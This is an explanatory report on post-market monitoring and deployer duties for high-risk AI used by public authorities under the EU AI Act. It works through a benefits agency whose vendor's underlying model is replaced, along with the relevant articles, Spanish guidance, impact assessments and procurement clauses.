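# Post-market monitoring and the duties of public authorities that use high-risk AI under the EU AI Act

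## Which systems, which duties and from what date

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, imposes heavy duties for "high-risk" systems and imposes light duties or none for most other software. One of the heavy duties is post-market monitoring, which requires the company behind a high-risk system to keep collecting data about its performance after release and to act on what it finds. Whoever uses the system has other duties, and for many high-risk uses that is a public authority such as a benefits office, a police force or a court. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed some but not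 all of the starting dates.

### A product-safety law

The Act uses the same method as EU law on toys, lifts and medical devices. A manufacturer must meet a list of requirements before selling the product, show that it has met them, and then monitor the product in use. Articles 8 to 15 list the requirements for high-risk AI systems. The company must manage risks, control the quality of its data, document the system, make it log events automatically, write instructions for use, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. A conformity assessment checks that it has done all this. Outside bodies seldom assess the systems that public bodies buy, and a company that sells a tool to benefits offices or courts carries out its own assessment. Among the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive applications, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment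 body, as the European Parliament and Council note in recital 43 of the Omnibus.

Article 72 requires companies to have a post-market monitoring system for after release, which Article 3(25) defines as all the activities by which a company reviews experience from the use of its systems to identify any need for correction. If a system turns out not to comply, Article 20 requires the company to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If a system leads to a serious incident, Article 73 requires the company to tell the national market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) says one aim of this reporting is to let authorities take corrective measures in time. The final guidance was due in August 2025 but had still not appeared in summer 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of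 Privacy Forum, a think tank.

The borrowed method is weaker for software that runs on another company's model than it is for a lift. A lift stays as it was when inspected, but such software can change overnight without any action by its seller or user.

### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The *provider* is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* is the person or body that uses the system under its own authority. Both definitions expressly include public authorities, and "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A ministry that builds its own fraud-detection model is therefore both provider and deployer, with the duties of each.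 An agency that buys a finished tool is at first only a deployer, but it can become a provider under Article 25, for example by putting its own name on the tool.

A system becomes *high-risk* under Article 6 by one of two routes. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product under the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, where that product needs an outside conformity assessment. Medical devices and lifts are typical. Article 6(2) covers the uses in Annex III, which fall into eight areas. Four of them matter most to public bodies:

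- **Benefits and public services (point 5).** Systems with which an authority judges whether people are eligible for essential benefits or services, or grants, reduces, revokes or reclaims them. A tool that scores housing-benefit claims for likely ineligibility is an example.
- **Policing (point 6).** Among others, systems that estimate the risk that a person will offend or reoffend, such as software that ranks suspects for a detective. (Article 5 bans such predictions outright where they rest on profiling or personality traits alone.)
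- **Migration, asylum and borders (point 7).** Systems that help officials examine applications, for instance by rating the reliability of the documents in an asylum claim.
- **Courts (point 8).** Systems that help a judge research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, such as a program that finds precedents and proposes how they bear on the dispute.

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets through the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not prevent a system from being classified as high-risk if the provider's marketing promotes those uses. A system can also be high-risk when an official takes the final decision. The lawyer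 Jade Kowalski, summarising the draft (Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*), notes that human involvement does not affect classification, because the Act requires human oversight of systems that are already high-risk.

Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares an assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, documents it and registers the system. The exception never covers a system that profiles people (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). As of that note's date, 20 November 2026, the Commission had not yet adopted the final classification guidelines, so the readings above are based on a draft.

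### The dates

The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the core of the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national supervisors were late. These core rules, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, cover the classification of systems, the requirements for them, and the duties of providers and deployers. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

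Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank could in principle use such a system for decades without complying, as long as its design did not change significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed significantly. AI components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems, including the border and visa databases, must comply by 31 December 2030.

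In recital 39, the European Parliament and Council tie the grace period for older systems to the date on which the first unit of the same type and model reached the market. A system first sold in 2027 therefore still counts as older if an agency signs a contract for it in 2029, provided the vendor has not changed the design. Legal 500 warns companies considering an early launch for this reason that a later significant change would bring the system within the Act. The advantage lasts less than three years for systems sold to the public sector.

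### Two duties that started before their subject

Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reporting, are in Chapter IX rather than Chapter III, and the Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX. Read literally, they have required providers to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents since 2 August 2026. But Article 3 does not define "high-risk AI system". Only Article 6 makes a system high-risk, and Article 6 does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

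For Annex I products, the original Act delayed Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027, a phrase broad enough to include Articles 72 and 73. The new text delays only three sections of Chapter III, which do not contain those articles. *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, accordingly records that the Omnibus brought the monitoring duty for these products forward to 2 August 2026. If that is right, makers of medical devices have a year less to prepare, even though the Omnibus was meant to give companies more time.

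Commentators disagree on whether Articles 72 and 73 have been postponed, and most do not discuss the question directly. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) leans the same way, saying that the deferral "is limited to Chapter III" and leaves other duties on high-risk systems in place, but its example is the transparency rules and it does not name Articles 72 and 73. The German firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), warns against assuming a blanket postponement and advises clients to check the date of each obligation separately. By contrast, Kowalski describes the obligations on high-risk systems as postponed without distinction, and Legal 500's list of duties that already apply includes neither article. The European Commission's draft guidelines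 treat classification "and the corresponding obligations" as having moved together. They are the nearest thing to an official view, but they are not binding, and the Commission published the draft in May 2026, before the Omnibus became law.

The later date is probably the better reading. Monitoring under Article 72 is meant to check whether a system still meets the requirements of Chapter III, which do not yet bind anyone. The Omnibus also gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, a deadline that makes sense if the duty begins three months later but very little if it began thirteen months earlier. Article 111(2) also supports the later date, since it limits the reach of "this Regulation" as a whole, including Chapter IX, and every Annex III system now in use was on the market before December 2027. This last argument may be too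 broad, because taken literally it would also exempt a high-risk chatbot from the transparency rules, which White & Case treat as already in force.

The legislators' decision to rewrite Article 72(3) without changing the article's starting date counts against these arguments. Only the Court of Justice can settle the matter. Until it does, a provider that learns of a serious incident risks little by reporting it. There is hardly any doubt for public authorities as deployers, because their own duties are in Article 26, within Chapter III, and clearly do not apply until December 2027.

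### A benefits agency and a changed model

Suppose a benefits agency handles 2,000 applications a month. It uses a vendor's tool that reads each application and selects some for extra checks. Those applicants wait longer and have to provide more documents. The tool runs on a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and which a third company, the upstream supplier, provides over the internet. The tool normally selects about 10% of applications, or 200 a month. Then the upstream supplier replaces the model. The share selected rises to 13%, or 260 a month, although the vendor has not changed its code and the agency has not changed its rules.

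The figure alone does not show whether the new model finds errors that the old one missed or puts 60 more people a month through pointless checks. The 260 people may not even include the 200 whom the old model would have picked.

The tool is very likely high-risk under point 5 of Annex III because it helps the agency judge eligibility for a benefit. Even if choosing files for a second look only prepares an assessment, the Article 6(3) exception does not apply, because the tool profiles individuals by evaluating their personal data. The example also assumes that the vendor first sold the tool in 2028, so that the transitional rules do not affect it and all the duties apply.

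| Duty | Who carries it | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure a conformity assessment before release; write the instructions for use | Vendor (provider) | 13, 16 |
| Collect and analyse data on performance in use | Vendor | 72 |
| Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that does not comply | Vendor | 20 |
| Report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority | Vendor | 73 |
| Monitor operation on the basis of the instructions for use; pass relevant information to the vendor | Agency (deployer) | 26(5) |
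| Suspend use, and tell the vendor and the authority, on reason to think the system presents a risk | Agency | 26(5) |
| Tell the vendor at once of a serious incident, then the authority | Agency | 26(5) |
| Keep the logs for at least six months | Vendor and agency, each for the logs it controls | 19, 26(6) |
| Agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the vendor needs | Vendor and upstream supplier | 25(4) |

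The upstream supplier owes none of these duties to the agency. It deals with the vendor, through the written agreement and the model documentation that Article 53 requires. The agency learns of a new model only if the vendor tells it or if agency staff notice that the number of selected files has grown.

There are four views on who should be responsible for noticing such a change and acting on it. The first is that the provider should be responsible for the whole life of the system, because it designed the system and can compare results across all its customers. The second is that the public body should monitor the system itself, since it sees the actual decisions and answers to the people they affect. The third is that the duties should bind the upstream supplier, because it caused the change by replacing the model and was the only one that knew in advance. The fourth is that the duties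 should be lighter and start later, because neither vendors nor public bodies can yet meet them at a reasonable cost.

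## The case for making the provider watch the system for life

The vendor of the benefits tool knows how the tool selects applications and still has the test cases it passed before release. The vendor can also compare customers. If twelve agencies use the tool and the share of selected applications rises at all of them in the same week, the cause is almost certainly the model. A rise at only one agency suggests that its applicants or its rules have changed. An agency that sees only its own figures cannot tell which explanation is right. Only the vendor can repair the tool, for instance by rewriting the instructions it sends to the model or by going back to an earlier version.

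Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, comes close to stating this view in Guide 13 (2025), on post-market monitoring. The guide makes the provider responsible for checking compliance throughout the life cycle and describes the deployer's part mainly as reporting incidents and abnormal behaviour. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, has argued for clear requirements that strengthen accountability, according to the European standards bodies' announcement *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). Medical device makers must already monitor their devices for as long as the devices exist, according to the Dutch health inspectorate's *Supervision of post-market surveillance* (IGJ).

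Making the vendor pay for monitoring also gives it a reason to build a tool that is cheap to monitor, for example by insisting on a fixed model version in its contract with the upstream supplier. If the agency paid instead, the vendor would save nothing by doing so.

### Article 72, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the amended text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, requires a documented monitoring system proportionate to the nature of the technology and to the risks. It does not mention company size, although Article 17 does for quality management as a whole. Proportionality is a reason to check a tool more often if another company can replace its model overnight than if the vendor trained the model once and stored it.

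The main duty is in paragraph 2, which requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse relevant data on performance throughout the system's lifetime. A provider that only waits for complaints therefore does not meet this duty. The Act does not define "systematically", but an October 2025 draft of the European standard on quality management, reproduced in iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines "systematic" as pursuing set objectives in a planned, step-by-step way.

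The provider must be able to judge from the data whether the system still complies with Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15). A rise in selections from 10% to 13% is not in itself a breach of those requirements. The vendor has to find out whether the tool still reaches the accuracy declared in the instructions for use, and whether officials can still understand and overrule its selections. A provider that tracks only accuracy can miss a failure of oversight. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital triage system that the provider retrains overnight for about a month during an outbreak of respiratory disease. Its accuracy stays stable, but clinicians notice that its explanations have become useless for discussions with patients' families.

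Monitoring must also cover interaction with other AI systems "where relevant". Suppose the agency uses a separate AI tool to turn scanned letters into text before the benefits tool reads them. An update to the scanning tool could change which applicants the benefits tool selects, and the vendor should look for that. This requirement doesn't cover the general-purpose model, because the Act treats a model as a component rather than an AI system. The vendor must still watch for changes in the model, since they affect the performance of the vendor's own system.

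The paragraph ends by excluding law-enforcement authorities' sensitive operational data, meaning data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The exclusion covers only the data, so a vendor whose software ranks suspects must still monitor the software, but may have to do so without knowing which suspects the police investigated or what they found. Totals that reveal nothing about a case probably fall outside the exclusion, though a cautious police force might refuse to share even those. Providers are therefore likely to know least about how their systems perform in policing, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty.

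Paragraph 3 requires a written monitoring plan and makes it part of the technical documentation under Annex IV. The vendor must therefore have the plan before release, keep it up to date and show it to the authorities on request. The Omnibus made the Commission's forthcoming template for the plan voluntary. The vendor of a benefits tool carries out its own conformity assessment, so no outside body reads the plan before release. The Act does not entitle the agency to see the plan either. The agency receives the instructions for use, but it has to ask for the plan in the contract if it wants it.

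Paragraph 4 lets some companies avoid running two monitoring systems. Makers of products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, may add the AI elements to the monitoring plan they already have, provided the protection is equivalent. Such a plan specifies what the maker monitors, how often and by what methods, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Banks and insurers have the same choice for systems under point 5 of Annex III, such as credit scoring. The benefits tool also comes under point 5, but its vendor is not a financial institution, so it has to build its monitoring from scratch.

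### Where the findings go

Two other articles oblige the provider to use what it learns. Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for the whole life of the AI system, and Article 9(2)(c) requires the provider to use its monitoring data to evaluate new risks. According to AESIA, the provider uses the risk assessment to decide which indicators to track, and revises the assessment when those indicators change.

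The weakness of this loop is that monitoring will not reveal a risk the vendor never thought of, because the vendor will have no indicator for it. The replacement of an upstream model is easy to overlook because nothing in the vendor's own code changes. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers in Pisa and staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 488 questions for providers of recruitment software. One question asks whether the provider has analysed the risks of model updates outside its control. A vendor that answers it honestly will have at least one indicator for a jump in the share of selected applicants.

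Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures and responsibilities for keeping the product compliant. The system must include post-market monitoring and a framework that sets out which managers and staff are responsible for what. The provider therefore has to make someone responsible for the monitoring.

A European standard, EN 18286, now covers this part of the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. A product that conforms to a standard cited by the Commission is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The October 2025 draft made monitoring part of the provider's compliance strategy and had separate clauses on the supply chain, changes to AI systems, monitoring, serious incidents and failures to meet requirements.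 *BS EN 18286:2026*, the description of the published version by the British standards body BSI, lists the same subjects.

The standard is likely to help a vendor more with procedure than with choosing what to measure. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it mainly to Article 17 and says it is not specific to any sector. A vendor could follow every step and still track the wrong figures for a benefits tool. The standards bodies expect further standards on risk management, logging and cybersecurity, which may narrow the choice of what to measure.

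### What a plan contains

Spain has published more concrete advice in Guide 13, one of 16 guides that AESIA and the Spanish digital ministry released in December 2025. The guides grew out of a sandbox, a supervised trial before market launch, which gave Spanish companies training and advice on twelve high-risk systems (AESIA, 2025). They are not binding. In *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act*, AESIA says it expects the Commission to draw on them for its own guidance and promises to revise them in light of the Omnibus. The examples in Guide 13 are invented for teaching, so its figures show how to write a plan but are not evidence of how well monitoring works.

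The basic unit of the plan is the indicator. AESIA gives the example of an insulin pump that records a blood sugar level of 115 mg/dL. This reading is data, and it becomes an indicator when the provider adds an acceptable range, here 70 to 99, and states what to do when a reading falls outside it, here to check the patient more closely. The provider chooses indicators from its risk assessment, has the system record them, sets up automatic alerts and gives its supervisors a screen for inspecting the records.

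AESIA distinguishes continuous from periodic monitoring. Continuous monitoring catches abrupt changes in things the provider can measure immediately, such as outputs per minute. Periodic monitoring consists of manual tests of things that take longer to judge, especially accuracy. AESIA recommends keeping a history of these test results. If the minimum accuracy is 98%, a fall from 99.8% to 99.6% and then to 99.2% triggers no alert, but the decline is visible when the three results are viewed together.

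The written plan then lists the data source, normal range and related risk for every indicator. It also describes the data flow, storage period and alerts. For each monitoring task, the provider records the purpose, frequency, person responsible and reporting method. The provider also includes a draft incident report and a list of training activities. AESIA would also welcome an independent evaluation where possible.

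On its own, AESIA's list of indicators could miss the change in the benefits tool. Its eight indicators for the AI system itself measure the number of outputs, their speed, the queue of waiting tasks, four versions of the error rate, and changes in the inputs. None measures how often the system gives each answer. After the model update, the tool still handles 2,000 similar applications a month at much the same speed, and nobody will know the error rate until staff have finished their checks. The share selected could therefore rise by three percentage points without an early alert. AESIA calls the list a minimum that providers should extend. Punzi and colleagues suggest watching for unexpected shifts in how a system ranks people, which is the kind of indicator the list lacks.

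### A plan for the benefits tool

The table sketches a plan for the vendor, with illustrative thresholds. It assumes that the tool runs on the vendor's servers and that, at release, staff found an error in 30% of the files it selected. A replay test runs the same stored applications through the old and new versions and compares the outputs.

| Indicator | Data source | Frequency | Alert threshold | Responsible at the vendor | Action on alert |
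|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the general-purpose model | Upstream supplier's notices and version labels | Daily | Any change | Engineering lead | Run a replay test on 1,000 stored applications; tell the agency |
| Share of applications selected | Tool's own records | Monthly | Below 8% or above 12% | Monitoring lead | Compare with other agencies; ask whether rules or applicants have changed |
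| Length and completeness of applications | Tool's own records | Weekly | Outside the past year's range | Monitoring lead | Look for a new form or a new group of applicants |
| Selected files in which staff find an error | Totals from the agency | Monthly, as a three-month average | Below 25% | Monitoring lead | Correct the tool or restore the old model; review the declared accuracy |
| Unselected files in which staff find an error | Agency's random check of 50 files a month | Every six months | Twice the share at release | Data scientist | Reassess the risk that the tool misses errors |
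| Share selected by age group and language | Totals from the agency | Quarterly | Gap between groups 3 points wider than at release | Compliance lead | Look for bias; update the risk assessment |

The range of 8% to 12% allows for chance variation. If each of 2,000 monthly applications had an independent 10% chance of selection, the number selected each month would have a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 13. Chance alone would then take that number outside 160 to 240 in fewer than one month in a hundred. A jump to 260 would trigger the alert at the first monthly check. Applications also vary with the season and the job market, so the vendor should adjust the range once it has a year of figures.

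The daily check on the model version costs the least of any item in the plan and is probably the most useful. It shows the vendor that the model has changed before the effects appear in the monthly totals. This works only if the upstream supplier labels its versions truthfully. Otherwise, the vendor can't detect the change until the outputs change.

### What if the agency sends nothing?

Three of the six indicators depend on the agency, and Article 72 does not oblige it to supply them. Paragraph 2 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers" or that the provider may collect from other sources. Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant" and "in accordance with Article 72", but the Article 72 wording is that deployers "may" provide data. An agency that reports a dangerous fault but never sends routine figures arguably complies with the law.

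The vendor still has its own duty to collect data actively. It can track the model version, the inputs and the share of cases selected, run replay tests, and follow court rulings or press reports about the agency. If the tool runs on the agency's own servers, however, the vendor may be unable to see the inputs or the share selected, which would leave it little beyond the model version and its own tests.

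The vendor would not see whether the additional checks are worthwhile. Suppose staff found errors in 60 of the 200 files selected each month before the update, and in 62 of 260 afterwards. The agency is now checking 60 more people a month to find two more errors. The vendor, seeing only that selections have risen by 30%, might equally conclude that the new model is better at finding mistakes. Two monthly totals from the agency would settle the question, and they need not contain any personal data.

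The vendor can obtain this data from the agency. Article 26 requires the agency to use and monitor the system according to the instructions for use. If the vendor's instructions require a short monthly report, the agency probably has to send it, regardless of what Article 72 leaves open. The two sides can also require the report in their contract, which is clearer and easier to enforce. A vendor that does neither has a weak excuse if it later says it had no data.

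Even the agency doesn't know how many errors the tool misses, because staff check the files it selects much more closely than the rest. AESIA gives a similar example of software that recommends employees for promotion, where the company cannot tell how a rejected candidate would have performed. AESIA recommends a control sample, a group of cases that people decide in the old way for comparison. This is why the table includes 50 random files a month. The agency's staff have to check these files, and the applicants may wait longer even though nothing about their files looked suspicious.

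Without a control sample, the vendor can also misjudge how well the tool works. If the vendor retrains the tool on completed checks, almost all the training data comes from people the tool had already selected. AESIA warns of this effect in the promotion example, where training software on the promotions it recommended increasingly reinforces its initial preferences. Measured accuracy may even improve while the tool keeps missing the same errors.

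More data would not remove the provider's conflict of interest. A provider that finds a serious change in its system may have to correct it for every customer, or even pay for a new conformity assessment. In Ferrario's triage case, the provider insists that the system has not changed, while many clinicians want a full and costly reassessment. The provider has sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions, so it could have compared them, but finding a problem could have put those contracts at risk. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers had made changes that the provider did not oversee. Ferrario presents the case as real but names neither the hospital nor the company, so the details are hard to check.

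The vendor's knowledge of the design has limits too. Punzi and colleagues point out that a company building on someone else's model remains legally responsible for the finished system but receives only limited information about the model. The vendor of the benefits tool knows its own instructions and test cases, but it may know no better than the agency why the new model processes an application differently.

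Finally, an agency may still be using a system after its provider goes bankrupt or closes. Article 18 requires member states to keep the technical documentation, which includes the monitoring plan, available to the authorities in that case, but the Act does not name anyone to carry out the plan. The agency would have to do the monitoring itself or find another company willing to take over as provider.

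## The case for making the public body watch for itself

The agency is the only party that can see what a changed model does to particular applicants. Suppose a local charity helps disabled people apply for benefits and fills in many of their forms with the same standard sentences. The old model ignored the repetition, but the new one treats it as a sign of copied claims, and 40 of the 60 extra people it selects each month are the charity's clients. An official who reads those forms every week would probably recognise the wording, but the vendor probably would not, because 40 applications from one charity would hardly show among the 2,400 or so that the tool selects each month across twelve agencies of this size.

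The agency also decides the claim. An applicant who waits too long for money complains to the agency or takes it to court, and blaming another company for changing the model is a poor defence. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by an AI-assisted decision can demand an explanation from the deployer. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the Commission's November 2026 guidelines on the transparency rules in Article 50 similarly define the deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, which "does not necessarily require technical control". An agency that doesn't understand the model therefore still has a deployer's duties.

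Some checks are legally easier for the agency than for the vendor. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to recital 9, such bias can also result from what deployers do. One condition is that no other party gets access to the data. The agency could therefore test whether the new model selects more disabled applicants, but it probably could not send their health records to the vendor for the same test. Article 4a allows such testing but does not require it.

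In 2021, while the Act was being negotiated, European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights organisations, and more than a hundred other civil-society groups called for a duty on users of high-risk AI, in addition to the provider's duties. Users would have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before deploying it. Article 27 later adopted the idea in a narrower form. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) examines the origins of that assessment and the elements a template for it should have.

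### The standing duties

The Omnibus did not change Article 26, which requires the agency to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the tool according to the instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 26*). If the instructions limit the tool to new applications, for instance, the agency may not run it on existing claimants to look for overpayments.

The agency must also assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An official who needs a manager's signature to release a file the tool has selected has little authority. But even good oversight of individual files is unlikely to reveal that the model has changed. If five officials share the work over 20 working days a month, the rise from 200 to 260 selected files gives each of them 2.6 files a day instead of 2. Every file may look like a reasonable choice,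 and nobody will notice the rise unless someone is assigned to count the selected files.

Where the agency controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. The agency designs the application form and scans the letters, so a new form could raise the share selected from 10% to 13%. If the agency keeps a dated list of its own changes, it can check this in an afternoon. The vendor might blame the model because it does not have that list.

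Article 26(11) requires the agency to tell people that they are subject to the use of the system, which means telling all 2,000 monthly applicants because the tool assesses every application. The agency need not tell them which model the tool runs on or that the model has changed, so an applicant who suddenly faces a check cannot link it to a model change. For policing, the notice rules of the EU's data protection directive for law enforcement apply instead, and they allow national law to delay or restrict the information.

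Employers must inform staff and their representatives before subjecting staff to a high-risk system at work. This would matter here if the tool also measured how fast officials clear their files. Every deployer must cooperate with the authorities in any action they take over the system. Police who use facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect must, in most cases, request authorisation within 48 hours from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They must also report on their use every year, whereas Article 26 requires no regular report from a benefits agency.

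### Registration

Article 26(8) requires public authorities to follow the registration rules in Article 49. The provider registers the system in an EU database. The authority then registers itself and its use of the system, with a summary of its impact assessment. The public can read most entries, but those for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. If an authority finds that a system it plans to use is not in the database, it must not use it and must inform the provider or distributor.

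The ban on using unregistered systems gives a public buyer a simple check before it signs a contract. For a benefits tool, the provider's entry also includes the instructions for use, so the agency can see in advance whether they mention model versions. Registration helps much less once the tool is running, because Annex VIII, which lists the contents of an entry, does not mention the version of an underlying model, and a system stays in the database when its model changes.

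The Omnibus did not postpone Section 5 of Chapter III, which contains Article 49, so the starting date of Article 49 is as unclear as that of Articles 72 and 73. Article 26(8) starts in December 2027 in any case.

### Does a new model make the impact assessment out of date?

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. According to the amended text in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, the assessment must describe:

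- the processes in which the deployer will use the system;
- the period and frequency of use;
- the groups of people whom it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking the provider's information into account;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- the measures the deployer will take if a risk materialises, including internal governance and complaints.

The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results, using a template from the AI Office. The European Commission invites comments on a draft of this template in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

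Article 27(2) requires the deployer to update the information if it considers, during use, that any of these elements has changed or is no longer up to date. The model's version is not one of the elements, so a new model doesn't by itself make the assessment out of date, but its effects can. If the charity's clients now make up a large share of the selected applicants, the agency has to revise its account of the groups at risk. Oversight may change too. If each check takes three hours, an increase from 200 to 260 checks a month raises the workload from 600 hours to 780. An agency with the same staff will have to hurry the checks or let applicants wait longer, and its description of human oversight may no longer be true.

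Whether an agency notices that its assessment is out of date depends largely on how precisely it wrote the assessment. A statement that some applicants may face delays stays true whether the agency checks 10%, 13% or 30% of them. If the agency wrote that it expected to check about 200 people a month and would review the assessment if the number passed 240, it knows that it has to act as soon as that happens.

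The word "considers" is a weakness, because an agency that never counts its selected files will never consider that anything has changed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter. It requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk processing, and Article 35(11) calls for a review at least when the risk changes, whether or not the agency thinks it has. The agency almost certainly needs such an assessment for a tool that profiles applicants. The amended Article 27(4) of the AI Act lets it carry relevant parts over into the fundamental rights assessment, so one review could serve for both.

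Article 27 does not require the agency to finish updating its assessment before it continues to use the new version, so when a change arrives overnight, the agency corrects the assessment later. It is also unclear whether the agency must send the updated assessment to the authority, because the duty to notify refers to the assessment "once" the deployer has performed it.

### When the instructions do not mention the model

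Article 26(5) requires the agency to monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use". The vendor writes those instructions, so it has a large say in what the agency must watch. Article 13 requires the instructions to give the tool's tested accuracy, any changes the vendor planned in advance, and the necessary maintenance, including software updates. If the upstream supplier introduces a new model on its own initiative, that change does not fit neatly under any of these. The agency can argue that the new model is a software update the instructions should have covered, but by then the model has already changed.

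Article 26(5) can be read narrowly, as requiring an agency only to carry out the checks in the instructions, or widely, as also requiring it to respond to anything a careful user would notice. The wide reading fits public bodies better. Under Article 26(3), a deployer's duties on use and oversight do not affect its other legal duties, and it would be odd if the duty to monitor displaced them. A benefits office, for example, must already decide claims lawfully and on correct facts. Still, a supervisor would struggle to penalise an agency for not tracking a version number the vendor had never mentioned.

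The Commission's guidelines could settle the question, but they are late. In December 2025 the Commission announced several sets of guidelines for 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). Its list, in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers. The Omnibus then added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines, but set no date. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), from May, still described guidelines for deployers as planned. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published even a draft of them.

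An agency whose instructions omit the model can still count the selected applications each month and break them down by office or by group. It can compare its results with the accuracy declared in the instructions, and ask the vendor for an explanation if the tool falls short. Officials can overrule the tool in individual cases. The agency can also stop using the tool at any time, and must suspend it if there is reason to think the tool presents a risk.

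The agency has no control over the change. The Act gives it no right to advance warning or to the version number, and it cannot rerun last month's applications through the old model if the vendor no longer hosts it.

### What a contract can add

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) provides ready-made terms for public buyers. The clauses are not binding (Inside Privacy, *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*), and the Commission describes them as a working document that does not reflect its official position.

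The clauses define "AI System" to include new versions, so the vendor's promises continue to apply after an update. The most useful promise is to maintain the level of accuracy that the agency writes into an annex until the contract ends. If a new model lowers the tool's accuracy below that level, the vendor is in breach even if someone else caused the change. The vendor must also keep its risk documentation up to date and send the agency each new version without delay. In return, the agency must supply non-confidential information that the vendor reasonably needs for risk management, which partly makes up for the lack of such a duty in Article 72.

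Several stronger rights depend on a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A rise from 10% to 13% may well not qualify. The clause on a new conformity assessment is narrower still, since it applies only when the system is "Substantially Modified by the Supplier". The supplier here is the agency's vendor, which can say that it modified nothing if the upstream company replaces the model.

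The clauses also reproduce most of Article 17's list of what a quality management system must contain, but leave out post-market monitoring. The Act still requires the vendor to do this monitoring, but the agency cannot point to a specific promise of it in the contract. The clause on helping with the fundamental rights impact assessment is optional.

| What the agency may want | Under the Act alone | With the model clauses |
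|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of a new model | No express right | No express right |
| Updated documents | Instructions for use, if the vendor revises them | New risk documents without delay; technical documents at least after a substantial modification |
| A test in its own environment | No express right | On request, before first delivery |
| An audit of the vendor | No express right | Once a year, or in relation to a substantial modification |
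| Power to refuse the new model or keep the old one | No express right | No express right |

An agency that wants control over updates has to write the terms itself. It could require 30 days' notice of any new model, a test that reruns the agency's stored cases before the switch, access to the old version for two months afterwards, and a version label on every output. The contract should also treat every replacement of the underlying model as grounds for an audit and new documents, regardless of who made the change.

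A vendor can only promise what its own supplier allows. If the supplier gives two weeks' notice, the vendor cannot honestly offer 30 days, and if the supplier retires the old model, nobody can keep it running for the agency. A national benefits agency may have enough bargaining power to get such terms, while a small town that buys a standard product will probably have to accept the vendor's contract or buy jointly with other towns.

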